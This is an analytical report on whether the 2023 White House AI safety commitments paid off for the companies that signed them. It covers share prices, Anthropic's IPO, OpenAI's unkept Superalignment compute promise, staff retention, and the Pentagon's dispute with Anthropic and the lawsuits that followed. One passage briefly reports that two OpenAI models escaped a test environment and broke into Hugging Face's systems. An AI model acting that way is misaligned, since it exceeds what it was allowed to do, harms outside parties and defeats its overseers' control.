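Five more listed companies signed in the September round: Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce. Other events make it hard to isolate the effect of the pledges on their share prices. Salesforce opened its annual conference on the day they signed, and shares in the software company Oracle fell sharply after disappointing results, which unsettled investors in similar businesses. Schumer's first Senate forum was due the next morning, so a rise or fall in Nvidia's shares that week could reflect new expectations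 about regulation.

Investors could also have expected the July announcement after the May meeting and months of talks, in which case share prices would have moved before the ceremony. The test is further limited because the companies with the most to gain from a reputation for safety may have been Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI, none of which had listed shares.

### What buyers of Anthropic's shares paid for

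Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares gained 17% on the first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

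Investors who bought Anthropic's shares accepted unusual limits on their power. The prospectus states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI, and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also limits shareholders' power, as does a company belonging to the founders, which holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Some investors may have thought that these arrangements would protect the business from a disaster. Others may have disliked them but bought anyway because revenue had grown 14-fold in a year. The share price reflects both the arrangements and the growth, so it cannot be used to tell which view investors held.

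Anthropic's presentation to investors suggests what it thought they wanted. In a video for them, Amodei said Anthropic had to manage the technology's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and running a viable business. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, read the S-1 as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He thought it played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is only one commentator's reading, but it fits the share-price losses that followed specific climate pledges. Investors may welcome a reputation for caution but still be wary of a promise that could stop a company from selling its best product.

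A company could also raise large sums without having signed. SpaceX, which owns the non-signatory xAI, sold a record $75 billion of shares in June 2026, a record Anthropic later broke. The comparison with Anthropic is weak because investors were also buying into SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, but xAI's missing signature evidently did not deter them.

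## 2023 to 2026: recruiting researchers who care about safety

A researcher who joins an AI company soon sees how it treats safety in practice and is likely to notice if it breaks a promise, whereas customers and investors have to judge it from outside.

Companies compete hard for these recruits because few people know how to build the most advanced models, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The recruits' work affects how fast a company's models improve, whether its research becomes products, and whom it can hire next.

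Safety research has also produced methods with commercial value. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists the method among its techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. It also turned GPT-3, which often just continued the user's text, into a model that followed instructions. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT came out of this work. A company might therefore want alignment researchers even if it cared only about sales.

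### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made the most specific promise to recruits on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment. The team would be led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. It had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The plan was to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised that over those four years it would devote to the problem a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far.

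The same announcement invited applications, especially from successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, and told them that "this is your time to make the switch!" Such researchers need computing power for their experiments, so the offer was worth more to them than a general statement of concern. Leike pointed out on Twitter that 20% was not a small amount, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

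By May 2024 the team had about 25 members besides its leaders. Not all of them came to OpenAI because of the promise, since most of its earlier alignment team had transferred to the new team, along with researchers from other parts of the company.

The team never received the promised computing power, according to six people familiar with it who are cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). It got a much smaller share of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, in which Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, while another said it had existed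 from the start.

Even this promise was hard to check. One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units every year, in which case the team should have received about 17 after ten months. It could also have meant five units a year for four years, or about four after ten months. Or it could have meant one or two units a year, with most of the total left until the end, so that the team should have received only one or two by then. The 20% also applied only to the computing power secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total had grown fivefold, the promised share would have shrunk to 4% of it.

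OpenAI could have used this vagueness to argue in its defence that most of the computing power was still to come, or that other teams' safety work counted, since the announcement had said that many teams would contribute. It did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and said the company had to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about controlling future ones. They did not say how much computing power the team had received.

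Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, followed in August. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the months before Leike resigned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Some departures had causes other than the missing computing power. Sutskever had not returned to work since the board crisis, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, one of them from Superalignment, for allegedly leaking information.

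The promise brought OpenAI publicity, and perhaps recruits, in July 2023. The company faced consequences for breaking it only when insiders spoke out ten months later. They might easily have kept quiet, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Such agreements made outsiders less likely to learn of a broken pledge. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

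Other OpenAI safety teams were also short-lived. The technology news site TNW reports that the AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and that OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI denied that it had also disbanded its Preparedness team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said the team's research leaders now reported to its head of safety.

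Safety researchers nevertheless kept joining OpenAI. Three of them describe their careers there in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang arrived in 2025 after leading a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, Mikita Balesni had helped found the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's broken promise may still have made such people harder or more expensive to hire.

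### Who moved and who stayed

The most widely quoted figures on staff come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that uses its data to help its start-ups hire. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still at the company after two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always keep up to date.

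Nolan reports newer figures that Zeki Data, a British company, shared with Fortune. In August 2026, Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignalFire, May 2025: staff still there after two years | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% (whole company) |
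| SignalFire, summer 2025: engineers hired for each one lost | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (all of Google) | 2.07 |
| Zeki, 2025: researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 |
| Zeki: average yearly growth in those jobs since 2022 | 152% | 97% | 27% | – |

The second row comes from a later SignalFire study, as reported by OODA Loop.

All four companies signed the White House commitments on the same day, so that pledge can't explain why Anthropic did better than the others. Anthropic's own safety policy might explain it by helping to keep staff, but it can't have attracted the people counted in the 80% retention figure, who joined before Anthropic published it. The figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

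Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is also small. If the group had 150 people, three more departures would have brought Anthropic down to DeepMind's 78%. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left the new AI laboratories out of its study of how long engineers stay because there was not yet enough long-term data on them.

The ratios of people moving between companies partly reflect the companies' sizes. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and every engineer was equally likely to switch, three would join Anthropic for each one who left it for OpenAI. That would still leave much of the eight-to-one ratio unexplained. SignalFire also thought some movement was natural because Anthropic was "the hot new startup".

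Growth distorts the hiring figures in a similar way. A company that doubles in size while a tenth of its staff leave makes 11 hires for each departure. One that grows by a quarter, with the same share leaving, makes only 3.5. If g is a company's growth over a year and r is the number of hires for each departure, the departures as a share of its starting staff are

g ÷ (r − 1).

At Zeki's average growth rates, about 7% of researchers left Anthropic each year (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21% left OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). Growth in 2025 may have differed from the average, but OpenAI would have had to grow at only about a third of its usual rate for its departure rate to match Anthropic's. So Anthropic probably did keep its researchers better. How much better is uncertain, because SignalFire, which counted a broader group of engineers, found only 2.68 hires per departure at Anthropic, compared with Zeki's 22.

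These figures don't explain why people stayed. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's retention to its intellectual culture, the freedom it gives researchers, flexible working, and engineers' liking for Claude, but did not mention safety. Fortune (2025) noted that rivals were using very high pay and strict non-compete clauses to keep researchers, so some people counted as loyal may have had little choice.

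Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had left because of cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research and shifted its attention to products. A researcher who left for any of these reasons might have joined Anthropic without giving its safety policy much thought.

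### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit researchers for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, by offering them very high pay. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers personally. Altman said that Meta had promised some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. TechRepublic reports that Amodei was unwilling to match such pay, so Anthropic's staff had to decide whether to give up a lot of money to stay.

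Meta's hiring in 2025 is very weak evidence that belief in Anthropic's mission kept its researchers there. In a memo of 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg named 11 recruits to Meta's new unit, including seven from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. But OpenAI was a much larger company. If it had three times as many suitable researchers as Anthropic, it would have supplied about six of those eight recruits by chance alone, only one fewer than it did.

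In Zeki's figures, which cover more people, Anthropic made 22 hires for every departure in 2025, the year of Meta's offers, so it can't have lost many of the researchers Zeki tracked. Meta's approach worked better at DeepMind. In the year to August 2026, Meta attracted 21% of those who left DeepMind, close to Anthropic's 25%.

Staying at Anthropic was also a good investment. OODA Loop put the company's 2025 value at $170 billion, and by the share sale of November 2026 it was worth about $1.5 trillion, almost nine times as much. Each employee's shares gained less than that because the company had issued new ones, but someone who refused Meta's money could still have become very rich. Meta's offers therefore show whether cash could move people, but not whether those who stayed did so out of loyalty to the mission or because they expected the share price to rise.

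### When staff hold the company to its word

Researchers who join a company because of its promises may later insist that it keep them. In Superalignment's case, insiders revealed a failure that outsiders could not have measured. But employees do not always push for caution. During the board crisis, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

Staff can also push their employer to match a rival's conduct. In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand signatories.

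A broader letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A copy of the signature list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

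The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to the letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so it was hardly a revolt against management. It required nothing of the companies immediately, and it gave them an argument against keeping a promise to pause alone. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would admit outside evaluators but put off the rest of the pacing plan until the whole industry acted. Still, employees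 could now quote the statement to the executives who had signed it.

Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. The company planned to issue them a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees could use that power to defend a safety promise, but many own ordinary shares that might lose value if the company held back a product.

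Such pressure can end in conflict, as it did when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The dismissals were first reported on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said, giving few details, that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers denied mishandling information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

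Public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets even from a trusted evaluator, and an employee can break a rule while doing useful safety work. But the dispute concerned the kind of outside testing that OpenAI had promised in 2023. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. If they are right that staff are afraid, OpenAI may find it harder to recruit researchers who care about safety and to learn of problems from those it already employs.

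In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The article drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, too few to show how common these doubts were. If staff persuade a company to hold back its best model, the company loses sales while the model stays unreleased, but it may avoid an accident that would cost far more.

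## 2023 to 2026: government contracts and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US government organised the White House commitments and was one of the world's largest buyers of technology. It could have rewarded signatories by buying AI only from them, but its purchasing rules never required that. In 2026 the defence department cut off one signatory, Anthropic, for insisting on limits that the commitments do not mention.

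### What federal buyers asked of suppliers

Biden's executive order of October 2023 left the purchasing rules to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB first had to advise agencies on using AI, including on outside testing, labels for AI-made content and independent checks of suppliers' claims, and then bring government contracts into line with that advice. The order did not tell agencies to prefer companies that had signed the July commitments, let alone to buy only from them.

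OMB's first memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, placed most of the duties on agencies. An agency that wanted to use AI where it could affect people's safety or rights, such as in deciding who receives benefits, had to assess the likely effects, test the system in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. These steps required information from the supplier. For generative AI, OMB also encouraged agencies to require in their contracts red-teaming results and, where feasible, reliable labels on AI-made content.

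In September 2024 a second memorandum, M-24-18, turned many of these suggestions into contract requirements. The requirements took effect for new purchases in late March 2025, but the Trump administration replaced the memorandum on 3 April, so they were in effect for less than two weeks.

| OMB memorandum | What agencies were to seek from suppliers | Overlap with the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
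| M-24-10, March 2024 | Documents on how a system works; for generative AI, red-teaming results and content labels | Testing, labelling, reports on models |
| M-24-18, September 2024 | Contract terms on documents, testing, labelling and reports of serious incidents | Much the same |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22, April 2025 | Information for testing "high-impact" uses; no training of commercial models on non-public government data without consent; easier switching between suppliers | Little beyond testing |
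| M-26-04, December 2025 | Language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral; the supplier's use policy and documents describing the model | Reports on models |

None of these memoranda required vendors to have signed the commitments. A signatory might have saved some time if it had kept its promises, because it would already have had test results and model reports to hand over. A company that had never signed could satisfy the same buyer by producing the same documents.

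The 2024 memoranda and their April 2025 replacements also left out national security systems, such as those the military uses for intelligence and command. Companies that wanted to sell AI for that work needed security approvals. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit, describes how the company obtained them. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the government also approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks cloud services. Lin's account of these approvals does not mention the White House commitments.

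### Four defence awards, three signatories

In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received awards with the same ceiling that summer. All of the companies except xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023.

Less than a week before the Pentagon announced xAI's award, the company's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI had apologised. Musk had also quarrelled openly with Trump in June, so political favour doesn't obviously explain the award. The Pentagon evidently wanted several suppliers of advanced models and didn't require any of them to have a pledge or a clean record.

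Four awards are a small sample, and because "up to $200 million" is a limit on spending, the Pentagon could have spent far more with one company than with another. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had signed the pledges on the same day as Anthropic but received none of these awards, although Amazon and Microsoft already sold a great deal of cloud computing to the military.

Civilian agencies also treated the companies much alike. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI had made a similar offer a few days earlier, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. The low prices gave the companies a foothold in government, and xAI got one even though it had not signed a safety pledge in 2023.

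### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. The contracts allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself would choose and attack targets. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the contract.

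The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

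Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

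Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk to national security, or he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

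Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

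Agencies obeyed quickly. The personnel office blocked Claude that day, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury followed on Monday. The Pentagon's formal letter reached the company on 4 March. The same morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March contains most of the government's case. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December that the military would have to call them for permission before making an exception to one of the two limits, which could leave a commander in combat waiting for the company's decision.

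He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the incident to the contractor Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had assured it that the company did not object to that use.

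Parts of the government's case failed in court. Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut the evidence. Government lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with a future version before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers ran security tests on each new version, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss tampering.

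The Pentagon had a much better argument for dropping Claude than for punishing Anthropic. A buyer may reasonably refuse a product whose limits it dislikes, and Anthropic did not dispute this. Lin made the same distinction in her first ruling, in March. "The Department of War could just stop using Claude," she wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

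### OpenAI's replacement deal

Hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said its models would run only in the cloud, under safety systems that OpenAI controlled, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI also said it had red lines against mass domestic surveillance and against directing autonomous weapons.

Accounts differ on how much the Pentagon conceded to OpenAI. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the department had accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's. *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI seemed to have given up the contractual limits Anthropic wanted, and that OpenAI said its other safeguards would have the same effect. Both accounts could be right if the contract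 only committed the Pentagon to obeying existing law and policy on surveillance and weapons. Amodei had objected that existing law allowed too much.

OpenAI later admitted that the announcement had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened some of the terms. It said the new wording would rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. If the Pentagon accepted that wording, it must have objected to more than the idea of such a limit when it dealt with Anthropic. How the negotiation was conducted, the limit on weapons or the public argument must also have mattered.

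OpenAI's technical safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear that a supplier could interfere with a military operation. Anthropic had a written restriction that it couldn't enforce, while OpenAI said it would keep control of the safety systems around its models. That control would make it easier for OpenAI to interfere.

In June 2026 a government directive targeted suppliers that restrict how the government uses their products. By then, refusing a contract term had become a risk for any AI company that sold to federal agencies.

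### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 9 March it sued in San Francisco over the designation under the older law, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors. Congress had reserved cases under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

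| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk, under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions during the case | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two judges to one |
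| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. Hegseth and Trump had both attacked the company's ideology. All but one of the documents justifying the designation came after Hegseth's announcement, and the earlier one, a preliminary report, offered no evidence of the alleged risks. Lin also found that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

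In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Under the 2018 law, the supplier's motives did not matter. Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

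Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her describing Anthropic's behaviour as "honest and upfront enforcement". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

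The judges in Washington said they did not disagree with Lin's reading of the older law, so both rulings stood. The government could not enforce the ban across all agencies or the wider boycott, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case again. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

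The courts' disagreement about motive affects how to classify Anthropic's losses. If the D.C. Circuit is right, they resulted from the company's conduct in refusing a contract term. If Lin is right, they resulted largely from its public arguments, and a quieter company with the same limits might have lost only the contract. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed briefs supporting Anthropic, notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech.

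### What Anthropic said it lost

Three Anthropic executives gave sworn estimates of the damage when the company sued in March. The Standard carried a Reuters summary of them.

| Business affected | Amount | What had happened by early March |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected defence contracts | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue | Anthropic expected to lose it immediately |
| All public-sector business forecast for 2026 | More than $500 million in annual recurring revenue | It could shrink or vanish if defence contractors left |
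| Future sales through a partner serving the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million | The partner had switched to a rival model |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | The dispute had disrupted them |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | The customer had paused it |
| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | The customer had cut it to $5 million |

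These sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. Some are also firmer than others. The $5 million cut had already happened, and the customer blamed it on the "situation" with the Pentagon. The $100 million was in sales Anthropic had hoped to make. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company in "deep fear, confusion and doubt", but they may still renew their contracts.

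The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave the largest estimate, saying that the government's actions could reduce revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The loss would depend on how many customers took Hegseth's announcement to mean that they had to cut all ties with Anthropic. Lin blocked the boycott less than three weeks after the company sued, so the estimate was never tested. The executives had reason to stress the damage, because a company seeking an emergency order must show that it faces serious harm, but they also risked prosecution if they lied.

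The government later replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that agencies had not terminated its federal contracts. Lin answered that her order had prevented the harm. Both could be right, since the order protected Anthropic from the boycott and demand for Claude was growing so fast that total revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. At the pace of the first half of 2026, $150 million was about 0.5% of a year's revenue. The D.C. Circuit judges who refused to suspend the designation in April also described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

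Rapid growth could hide large losses, however. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic still warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whichever way the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The quality of Anthropic's models limited the damage in government too. In April Anthropic gave several agencies access to Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to news reports in the court record, the users included the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, seven weeks after Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again.

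### A week at the top of the app store

Many people responded to the dispute by downloading Claude, which became the top free app in Apple's US store on Saturday 28 February, the day after the break. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the market research company Sensor Tower that American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and by another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained 9%.

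Removals of ChatGPT were 295% higher on the Saturday than the day before, but the effect on OpenAI was smaller than that figure suggests. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes an app on a given day, a 295% rise means that about four in 1,000 do. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but people probably use it less at weekends, and Lee found that the number was only 2% lower than the week before.

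Claude's daily American users grew by about 27% from Friday to Sunday. ChatGPT had roughly 60 times as many mobile users, so if that ratio held in the United States, Claude's gain was less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's audience. Income from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 60% over the Friday and Saturday. Buying a subscription is better evidence of commitment than downloading a free app, but most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that paid by usage.

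Claude was becoming more popular before the break. It ranked 124th in Apple's app store on 28 January and entered the top ten in mid-February, after an advertising campaign that mocked plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT. By 22 February it was again more than 20 places below the top. The dispute therefore probably explains most of the later jump to first place, but the earlier fall shows how quickly an app can lose a high ranking. Anthropic had also released a feature for importing memories from other chatbots, which made switching easier.

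Some of the new users may have switched to Anthropic mainly to punish OpenAI. Axios reported that people calling for a boycott of ChatGPT also cited the fact that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated $25 million to a group supporting Trump. Users could have left ChatGPT over the donation without having any view on autonomous weapons.

Claude was still in first place on 3 March, when Lee's figures end. It is much less certain whether the new users stayed. The rush did not make Anthropic widely known, since nearly three quarters of Americans polled in March and April had no opinion on whether to trust it. Revenue kept rising, but new models and business customers could explain that growth without the users who joined that weekend.

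### A costly refusal and the promises of 2023

Anthropic knew much of what it risked by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth had named the penalty on 24 February, and Amodei turned him down two days later. That makes the refusal a costly signal in the sense used by Imbrie and colleagues at CSET. A company that wanted only to look principled could have published an essay on surveillance and then accepted the terms. Customers could confirm the refusal without an auditor because the president announced it himself.

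Anthropic may have sacrificed less than it seemed to by refusing, if it expected the refusal to win customers or keep staff. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had publicly backed its position. But it could hardly have counted on reaching first place in the app store or on a judge blocking the boycott, and it could have lost far more than it did.

The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for sticking to its terms, not for breaking a promise. The same conduct that made the company unacceptable to the Pentagon reassured some other customers. The measured gains were brief changes in app use and most of the claimed losses were forecasts, so it is unclear whether Anthropic gained more than it lost.

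The episode also provides little evidence about the value of signing the White House commitments in 2023. Those commitments set no limits on military use, so Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful uses" without breaking them. The two disputed limits came from its usage policy and its contracts, not from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which took over the work, had also signed the commitments.

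## 2024 to 2026: whether companies that kept their pledges earned more

Keeping the White House commitments might have benefited a company even if signing them did not, because customers, officials and recruits could have favoured signatories that kept their word. Testing this requires a measure of how well each company kept its promises. The most thorough is the study by Wang and colleagues, which covers all 16 signatories.

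### What the signatories disclosed

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company brings in outsiders to attack its models. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and used the AI search service Perplexity to find any they had missed. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

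| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
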